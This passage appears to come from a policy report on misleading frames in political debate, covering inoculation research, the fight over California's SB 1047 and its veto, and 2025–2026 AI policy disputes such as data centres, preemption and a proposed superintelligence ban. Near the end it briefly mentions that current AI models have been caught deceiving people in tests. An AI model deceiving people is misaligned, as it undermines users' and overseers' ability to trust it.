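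An early reply therefore cancels the first message and also affects what people read next. This finding should be read with some caution, because the participants were Northwestern University students and people from the surrounding area, mostly Democrats and unusually well informed about politics. They also chose their articles in a laboratory, where there was little else to do. Druckman and colleagues expected the result to be weaker on issues people care about less, because people would not bother to look for more information. A late reply may therefore still work for an obscure clause, at least until a slogan makes it widely known.

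Chong and Druckman's *Counterframing Effects* (2013) varied when and how often people saw a counterframe. Its success depended on how strongly they held the opinion they had formed from the first frame. People with weak opinions forget the first message and tend to follow the latest one, so a counterframe can succeed even after a delay. People with strong opinions judge the counterframe by what they already believe and often dismiss it. A campaign usually faces both kinds of people at once, so no single timetable suits everyone.

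### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, or "prebunking", is meant to reach people before a misleading frame does. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. An inoculation message warns people that somebody will try to mislead them, shows them a weak version of the argument and explains what is wrong with it.

In a 2017 study of about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether warnings and rebuttals can protect accurate information from misleading claims. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Also showing them a misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed eliminated the gain. A short warning beforehand that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about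 a third of it, and a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved about two thirds.

A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found an average effect of about d = 0.43 compared with no message, which is equivalent to moving an evenly split public to 67% on one side. Effects outside the laboratory are smaller. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the techniques.

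The effect of inoculation fades with time. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with more than 11,000 people. Written and video inoculations could still have an effect after about a month, while the benefit of an educational game disappeared sooner. Short reminders prolonged the effect, apparently because people have to remember the lesson to use it.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, covering 33 experiments, found that inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable material without making them more distrustful overall, contrary to what critics had suspected. But most of those experiments asked people to judge headlines or social media posts, which is quite different from resisting a slogan about a bill.

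The recent evidence closest to a real political dispute comes from experiments that John Carey, Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues published in 2025 on false claims of voter fraud in the United States and Brazil. Explaining in advance how officials keep elections secure increased people's confidence in the results. So did corrections from sources with no obvious motive to defend the winner, which supports Berinsky's idea. A follow-up suggested that the facts about security increased confidence and that warning people about false claims had no additional effect.

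If that is right, campaigners should spend more effort explaining the proposal and less predicting that opponents will lie. That would also be fairer, because a warning that "they will try to scare you" can make people dismiss sound criticism along with false claims, and it would mislead them if the critics had read the bill correctly.

### What a campaign can expect

A good correction can raise the share of readers who reject a false claim by roughly ten percentage points, going by Berinsky's full sample. If it reaches one person in five, rejection among the whole public rises by about two points. Repetition can keep that gain from fading, but it is unlikely to win back many supporters.

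A counterframe can raise support more than a correction can, because it gives people a reason to favour the policy. It has to be about as persuasive as the frame it counters, and it should appear in the same news story if possible. A week's delay matters a great deal once people have started looking for articles that agree with them, though it matters little if the debate is about an obscure clause.

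Inoculation is worth trying when the attack is predictable and the vote is near. Four weeks passed between McCaughey's radio interview and the Senate committee's decision to drop the counselling provision, so the effect of an explanation in early July might have lasted long enough to help. But the bill's sponsors would have had to guess which of its thousand or so pages opponents would attack.

All of these experiments studied ordinary readers, and none tested whether a legislator would keep a clause. Isakson's remark that the claim was "nuts" came from a newspaper interview on August 10, 2009. Three days later, the committee announced that it had dropped the provision.

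## Did misleading claims defeat California's SB 1047?

Misleading claims alone probably did not defeat SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The claims circulated for months and may have led the bill's author to weaken it. But both houses of the legislature still passed it by wide margins, and by then it no longer contained the clause behind the most alarming claim. The governor gave a different reason for the veto, one that is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later.

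### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was meant to prevent catastrophes such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It placed its main duties on developers of "covered models", which the bill defined mostly by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer had to write and follow a safety protocol, test the model, protect it from theft and be able to shut it down.

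The bill's details changed repeatedly. The table compares the April 16, July 3 and final versions of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

| | April 16 | July 3 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New models covered** | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Same as July |
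| **Fine-tuned models covered separately** | None | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, if computing cost over $10 million |
| **Standard for the safety protocol** | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| **Shutdown** | All copies held by "a person" | "A covered model", plus modified versions the developer controls | Only models the developer controls |
| **Officer's yearly statement** | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury |
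| **Fines for developers** | For any violation | For any violation from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| **New state body** | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, issued guidance and advised the state attorney general on violations. The April text also let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Legislators removed this "limited duty exemption" in June.

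### Could developers go to jail?

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, wrote a letter that about 140 AI start-ups also signed. In it, the firm warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

The version of the bill at the time did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But in California a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. Wiener (2024) pointed out on July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that an officer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed a crime.

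In a legal reply on August 2, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. But it argued that officers would still have to swear to uncertain judgements, such as how much harm a model might do, and would list every conceivable risk to protect themselves. This objection is reasonable but much weaker than the claim about jail.

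From the New World, a blog that opposed the bill, quoted a Senate committee's estimate that jailing people under the perjury clause could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate suggests that officials thought someone might go to jail for lying, but not that anyone would go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

Changes to the bill made the claim harder to rebut. The April text said that a developer who made a "good faith error" about the exemption, reported it promptly and stopped using the model would still be in compliance. Legislators deleted that provision along with the exemption, so a founder who looked up the July text would have found the word "perjury" but nothing nearby about honest mistakes.

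Some opponents also said that developers would have to make promises they couldn't keep. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) said the exemption would make them "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption was optional, and developers that did not qualify could still train their models if they took the required precautions. The July text added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

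### Start-ups, open models and China

Opponents often said the bill would crush start-ups. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an a16z partner asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries and the cost of data. It included only the market price of the computing power. The interviewer added that by the bill's standards a 1990s Apple Macintosh would have been a national security threat. This confused a computer's speed with the total computation used in training. At about a billion operations a second, that Macintosh would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's computing threshold.

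Andreessen Horowitz made a better point in its legal letter, that the July text set no minimum price for fine-tuning. But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost about $30 million, far more than most start-ups could afford. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, already exceeded that threshold. Their developers had trained those models from scratch, so the higher threshold applied and the bill did not cover them. Finally, the firm wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that this misread the definition of "developer", which excluded people who made smaller modifications.

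Wiener's reply that start-ups were not covered was also too simple. Some young AI companies have raised enough money to spend $100 million on a model, and the bill would have covered any that did. Smaller companies could also have lost access to a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down.

The claim about open models had more truth in it. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and change the models. Midha said the bill would leave American open-source research "completely crushed". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued in August that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

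Wiener overstated the effect of recent amendments when he said they had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown requirement did not apply to such copies. The July text required the shutdown of modified versions only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it did not apply that limit to "a covered model". Brookings calls the wording ambiguous, and the final bill fixed it.

Even then, developers remained responsible for some risks from models they had released. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers could be liable for models they "directly control", but the duty of care also covered copies that others had modified. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model was not reasonable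 care. The bill could have discouraged companies from openly releasing the largest models. But it would not have ended open-source AI, because nearly all open models were far too small to be covered.

The claim that China would gain was a forecast. Andreessen Horowitz argued that Chinese companies were catching up and that developers would leave California to escape the bill. Wiener answered that moving would not help, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. But the July text's definition of a developer did not mention doing business in California, and Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers doubted that courts would apply the law elsewhere. Both sides were too confident. Compliance costs might have slowed American companies a little, but opponents offered no estimate of how much, and the largest developers had already promised the White House to do similar safety testing.

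### What supporters got wrong

Wiener's most serious error was telling the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's text that day let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 10% of a model's computing costs for a first violation, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The fines would not have started until 2026, but a founder who trusted Wiener's letter would have misunderstood an important legal risk.

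Brookings made a smaller mistake of the same kind. It said the final bill let the attorney general sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill did set a similar condition for fines, but events far less serious than a catastrophe would have met it. The bill listed court orders separately, without that condition, so the attorney general could apparently have asked a court to enforce the rules before anything went wrong.

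In its 2024 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection promised "to set the record straight" and called the requirements "not onerous". It correctly said that the bill created no licensing system and did not ban large models. But it also doubted that developers could meet one of the bill's main duties.

### The better objections

The duty concerned modified models. Under the June amendments, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model until somebody else had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations on it, nearly a third of the computation needed to train a covered model. The committee compared this threshold with figures for OpenAI's GPT-4. A leaked document suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI said a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. Somebody could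 therefore change a model substantially with a tiny fraction of the threshold, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

A developer could reply that the bill required only reasonable precautions, and that it could test how its model behaved after fine-tuning before releasing it. That reply works for modifications the developer can foresee, but it is weaker for an open model that thousands of strangers may alter for years.

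Critics also found the standards vague. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* asked how developers could know which protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed. Courts have applied the final standard, reasonable care, for centuries, and Brookings argues that negligence law already held AI developers to it. But courts often judge what is reasonable by looking at established practice, and frontier models had little. Some developers would have had to wait for a lawsuit to find out what the law required.

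The deepest disagreement was over whether to regulate models at all. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, responds in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a capable model can be used for almost anything and that nobody can recall it once its weights are public. He also predicts that rules for every use of AI would burden small companies more than SB 1047 would have.

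Whether a law should regulate AI models or their uses depends largely on which harm it is meant to prevent. A bank that uses AI to assess loans knows more about the risks than the model's developer, and regulators can find the bank. A terrorist who uses an open model to design a weapon will ignore rules about use, so the developer may be the last one able to prevent the harm. SB 1047 addressed the second kind of danger, which makes its focus on models defensible. Someone who thinks that danger is remote could still reasonably oppose the bill.

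### The August amendments

In mid-August an Assembly committee passed the bill with the changes shown in the table's last column. False statements in the documents would now bring civil penalties instead of a perjury charge. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and assigned updates of the thresholds to an existing agency. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, had asked for the amendments' limits on enforcement before any harm occurred. At least one amendment made the bill stricter, by starting yearly outside audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

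The perjury clause is the best candidate for an override in this case. Legislators removed it after a misleading campaign against it, and neither side seems to have had a strong reason to keep it. But critics had also raised fair objections to it, and Brookings says perjury convictions are so rare that removing it might have made little difference. No public record from the time shows which argument persuaded Wiener.

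Dropping the clause did not satisfy the main opponents. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (August 23, 2024), a business coalition said that no clarification could "fix what is broken at its core" and called for national rules. OpenAI also opposed the bill, and Senator Wiener's office remarked in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision". A company can reasonably prefer a federal law to a state one, but Wiener could not have met that objection by amending the bill.

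The Senate approved an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day. The campaign may have reduced support for the bill, but not nearly enough to defeat it in the legislature.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might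 be justified if Congress did not act.

Newsom's veto message did not repeat the claims about jail, start-ups, open-source AI or China. It described the bill as covering only the most expensive models, which contradicts the claim that it would cover the average start-up. Newsom may have believed that claim earlier, but he did not when he signed the message.

His objection about small models was fair. Regulators could have updated the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. Supporters accepted that gap to spare small companies. The complaint about "basic functions" was more misleading. The bill's duties applied to the company that had trained a large model, but a reader might conclude that a shop using the model to answer customers' questions would face strict standards.

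Few people on either side seem to have believed that Newsom wanted a broader bill. Mowshowitz points out that only weeks earlier the governor had worried about a "chilling effect" on smaller developers, which is a reason to cover fewer models. Mowshowitz thinks Newsom vetoed the bill because of concern for the industry, lobbying and his presidential ambitions. That is plausible, since much of Silicon Valley had pressed for a veto, but he infers it from the weakness of Newsom's stated reason and has no direct evidence.

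Lobbying is also hard to separate from misleading frames, because lobbyists use them. A lobbyist might have persuaded Newsom with a false claim, a sound argument about costs, or a reminder of who pays for campaigns. Briefing notes from September 2024 would help distinguish these. If false claims misled the governor, the notes should show his staff repeating them after the August amendments. If he sincerely worried about small models, his staff should have discussed them in the notes and asked Wiener to cover them in the bill. If political pressure decided the matter, the notes might mostly record who was calling, with little analysis of the text. Without such records, the best available evidence is what Newsom did next.

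### Two laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had been one of the bill's best-known critics, helped lead the group. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, which drew on the group's work, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 more closely. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and imposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

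| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties apply to** | Developers of models with over $100 million of computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ban on unreasonably risky releases** | Yes | No | No |
| **Shutdown capability** | Yes | No | No |
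| **Yearly outside audit** | Yes | No | No |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine for a first violation** | 10% of computing costs, so at least $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 makes it hard to accept Newsom's stated reason for the 2024 veto. Like SB 1047, it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a small but dangerous model either. It also reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. Newsom could answer that a disclosure law is less likely to create false confidence because people would expect less protection from it. But the two bills differ most in what they require of developers, which suggests that he objected mainly to the burden on the industry. He may have held that view sincerely, or lobbyists may have pressed it on him.

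Supporters also presented SB 53 differently, describing it as a transparency law, and its safety provisions are called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Nobody could plausibly claim that publishing a safety plan would send founders to jail or switch off open models. SB 53 also had a broader coalition. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53, although the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups still objected.

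SB 53 cannot show that better framing would have saved SB 1047, because the content, the framing and the coalition all changed together. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 for SB 53, but that vote did not cover the requirement to publish safety plans, which the Assembly added afterwards, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. New York provides a slightly better comparison, since its legislature passed a demanding bill and the governor still insisted on a milder one under the same name.

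### How well the older cases predicted this one

The table rates SB 1047 on the features drawn from the older cases, with separate ratings for the perjury clause and the whole bill because different people decided the outcome of each.

| | Perjury clause, August 2024 | Whole bill, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Frame** | Developers will go to jail | It will crush start-ups and open-source AI |
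| Victim or moral violation | Yes | Partly |
| Dread or unfamiliarity | Yes | Yes |
| True element | Yes | Yes |
| No earlier public understanding | Yes | Yes |
| Partisan sponsor | No | No |
| Cheap to drop | Yes | Yes, for the governor |
| No strong defender | Yes | No |
| Low trust in responsible body | Partly | Partly |
| Who decided | Wiener and an Assembly committee | Governor |
| **Did the frame decide the outcome?** | Possibly | Cannot tell |

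The perjury clause fits the older pattern because, like the counselling payment in 2009, it was a small part of a bill whose sponsor cared much more about the rest.

The features were less helpful in explaining what happened to the bill as a whole. Its committed defenders, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, helped it through the legislature but could not stop a veto. The rating for "cheap to drop" also depends on who is deciding, which makes it easy to adjust once the result is known. Wiener would have lost the whole proposal by giving in, while Newsom lost very little because he had just signed more than a dozen other AI bills and could promise a better version later.

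The jail claim also seems to have spread less widely than frightening phrases about unfamiliar subjects did in the older cases. It alarmed founders and investors, but there is little sign that it reached the general public as "death panel" did. No party adopted it, and Democrats argued both for and against the bill.

The list omits how much opponents stand to lose. No industry had much at stake in the counselling payment, so it was reasonable to look to the slogan for an explanation. But the companies and investors who fought SB 1047 expected it to cost them money, and they would have opposed it whatever anyone said about jail.

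## Which disputed frames shape AI policy now?

Most frames used in 2025 and 2026 have attracted attention without changing much law. The clearest exception is the complaint that data centres use too much water and electricity. It has stopped or altered building projects, partly because local councils can often refuse them. The table gives a verdict on six frames, using the three questions set out at the start.

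| Frame | Main users | Is it misleading? | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres drain water and raise bills | Local opponents, some progressives | On water nationally, yes; on bills, it depends on the region | Projects blocked, delayed or redesigned |
| A "patchwork" of state laws | White House, AI investors | Partly | A presidential order, and perhaps New York's law |
| A race with China | White House, opponents of a pause | Contested forecast | Federal strategy, though its separate effect is unclear |
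| "Doomers" and rules that serve incumbents | White House, AI investors | Often | Attention only |
| The superintelligence ban would criminalise today's AI | Opponents of the bill | Mostly fair | Attention only |
| "Surrendering human free will" | Axios, critics of Anthropic | Yes, as a headline | Attention only |

### Water, power and the local council

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new AI data centres. According to its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), new centres must not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and local people must be able to reject them. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 57% of Americans opposed a data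 centre in their community and 77% worried that AI data centres would increase electricity costs.

The best national estimates come from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It estimated that all American data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. They also consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site, roughly 0.1% of what American public water systems supply. The power stations that served them consumed about 12 times as much, partly through evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

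These figures predate much of the AI building boom, but they are low enough that it is misleading to say data centres are draining the country's water. The claim can be true locally. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states, found that data centres added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay in 2025–26 to keep enough power stations available. Yet a 2025 study by Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group found that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, because more customers were sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Whether a new data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on how much spare capacity the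 region has and who pays for new lines and power stations.

The industry also misleads when it frames resource use per request. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about five drops of water. The estimate may well be accurate, but it leaves out the energy used to train the model and the water used by power stations. A town also can't learn from a per-request figure alone how much electricity and water a data center will use to handle billions of requests.

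Local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project run by an AI security firm. The total includes delays that may prove short, and residents also objected to noise and lost farmland. In Tucson, Arizona, where water was a central complaint, the city council unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025. The developer then pursued the site without the city, using a design cooled by air instead of evaporating water. Air cooling generally needs more electricity, so addressing the complaint about water may have worsened the one about power.

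These decisions are not clearly overrides, because water supply is part of a data centre's technical merits and a council in a desert has good reason to ask about it. A decision would be an override only if the council rejected a centre because residents had false beliefs about how much water that centre would use.

The national moratorium bill is also meant to slow AI down, though its conditions on electricity bills and water do not reveal this. Sanders said the moratorium would allow time to work out how to make AI safe, according to Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026). A voter worried only about electricity prices might not realise that the bill has this second purpose.

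### A patchwork of state laws

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters say AI companies face a "patchwork" of state rules, and often mention that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. President Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in his December 2025 executive order.

The number of state AI bills is a misleading measure of the burden on companies, because it would lead a reasonable listener to think a company must already obey dozens of conflicting laws. By the summer of 2025, 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many were narrow, covering such things as faked images or how state agencies use AI. The two best-known state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set different deadlines for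 reporting serious incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting New York's shorter one. The general complaint about conflicting state laws is still fair, because fifty legislatures could eventually write rules that do conflict, and small companies would find it hardest to keep up.

The word "patchwork" can also mislead people about the remedy, because it suggests that a single national standard will replace the state rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but set no national standard to replace them. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The food companies that fought Vermont's label for genetically modified food had an easier case to make, since Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a weaker federal one.

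Later proposals do contain federal rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the 2025 ban, has since proposed a bill whose full name includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The bill would also make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft that defines frontier developers, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is a reason for uniform rules, which can be strict or lax.

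So far the frame has changed executive policy more than legislation. Trump's order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. But SB 53 is still in force, and RAISE is due to take effect in January. The frame may have influenced RAISE. When Governor Hochul signed it, she said it built on California's law and created a "unified benchmark". That suggests uniformity was one reason for the rewrite, although the companies that wanted a milder law had other reasons too.

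### The race with China

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argued against a moratorium, saying that China is not slowing down.

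One of several beliefs this frame encourages, that China is developing AI without restraint, is wrong about Chinese law. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. But those rules deal largely with political content, and they do not show that China would slow its most advanced research.

The other beliefs are forecasts. Nobody knows whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage, or whether a few months' delay would cost the United States its lead. If the lead is as large as Trump says, a modest safety rule should not be enough to lose it, but a long American pause that China did not match might be. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, told reporters that some people in the tech industry objected to a mandatory pause without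 an international agreement. That objection is reasonable, and the bill only partly addresses it by instructing officials to seek such agreements.

The race frame therefore rests on a contested forecast. It becomes misleading when a speaker treats the outcome as certain or implies that every rule would do as much harm as a total halt.

The race frame's influence on policy is hard to isolate. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. But politicians have cited the race to defend strict limits on selling AI chips to China, and others have cited it to defend relaxing them, arguing that Chinese companies should depend on American technology. Since the frame can support opposite policies, other factors must determine which one a government chooses. Supporters of safety rules use the frame too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has called for an enforceable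 agreement with China to "end the reckless competition".

### "Doomers" and incumbents

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage. Investors who oppose AI regulation often make the same accusation and call supporters of safety rules "doomers".

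A reasonable listener would take "doomers" to mean people who are convinced that AI will destroy humanity, so the label is misleading when it also covers people who are less certain, or who want regulation but reject a ban on superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the ban in a personal capacity, is close to the view the label implies. He said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also endorsed the ban, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (both quoted in Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and possibly a temporary pause, but says the bill goes too far.

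The accusation that AI regulation favors incumbents fits some laws better than others. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act reserve their main duties for companies with large revenues, so small competitors avoid most of the cost. A large company might still gain from a rule that requires what it already does, such as publishing a safety plan. The accusation is stronger against the superintelligence bill. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to get a federal charter. Established companies could more easily pay for the lawyers and testing.

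Even when the accusation is accurate, it does not settle whether a rule is good. A safety rule can prevent accidents and also benefit the company that asked for it. Accusations from the other side have the same limitation. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would stop "AI oligarchs" from building uncontrollable machines. Voters can learn from this whom to blame, but not whether the bill would work.

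### What the AI money bought

Large AI companies and their leaders funded both sides of the debate over AI rules in the 2026 midterm campaign, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which opposes rules it thinks would constrain innovation, had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants AI safety rules, had received $40 million from Anthropic.

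In an investigation for Bellingcat, an investigative news organisation, Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the ads from both networks often did not mention AI. Each network also used separate committees for voters of different parties. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Groups funded by Public First Action likewise backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas.

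These ads make no claim about an AI proposal, so they do not meet the definition of a misleading frame. But viewers would have had little reason to think that AI policy was the motive behind them. The choice of subject also suggests that the campaigns' strategists did not expect arguments about AI to win many votes.

The money could still influence legislators. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and he lost his congressional primary. Other politicians may have concluded that sponsoring an AI law is risky, whatever the ads were about. But the result was poor for the group's policy aims. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

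By mid-October, Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million on campaigns. Koltai's figure of about $52 million is larger because it includes transfers to other committees. Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. Leading the Future had even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Public First gave another $3 million to a group backing the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

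Hashim and Irwin attribute Leading the Future's troubles mainly to voters who "overwhelmingly want AI regulation". Counting each network's winners in November would not test that explanation well, because most of Leading the Future's recent spending had gone to races that were not close, and a candidate can win with AI money after a campaign about other issues.

### Would the ban criminalise today's AI?

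Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Two weeks earlier, a conservative site had published *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026). In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) made the charge more carefully, citing the bill's text.

The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that outperforms people in most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Violators could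 face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the list. If that description is right, the leading companies would be breaking the law by keeping their current models. A court might decide that the item on research covers only models that can automate all of AI research, not those that still need human direction. But researchers have also caught current models deceiving people in tests, and deception is on the list too, so such a ruling would not be enough to make those models legal.

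Reason's charge is therefore mostly fair. Unlike the claim that SB 1047 would send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse, it concerns a bill with explicit prison sentences and a broad list of banned traits. The charge is misleading only if people take "today's AI" to mean every AI product. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and its official summary limits the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A post on X that Marcus reproduces wrongly said that "all AI development in the United States will be paused". It had 309,000 views, compared with 111,000 for Sanders's own post about the pause.

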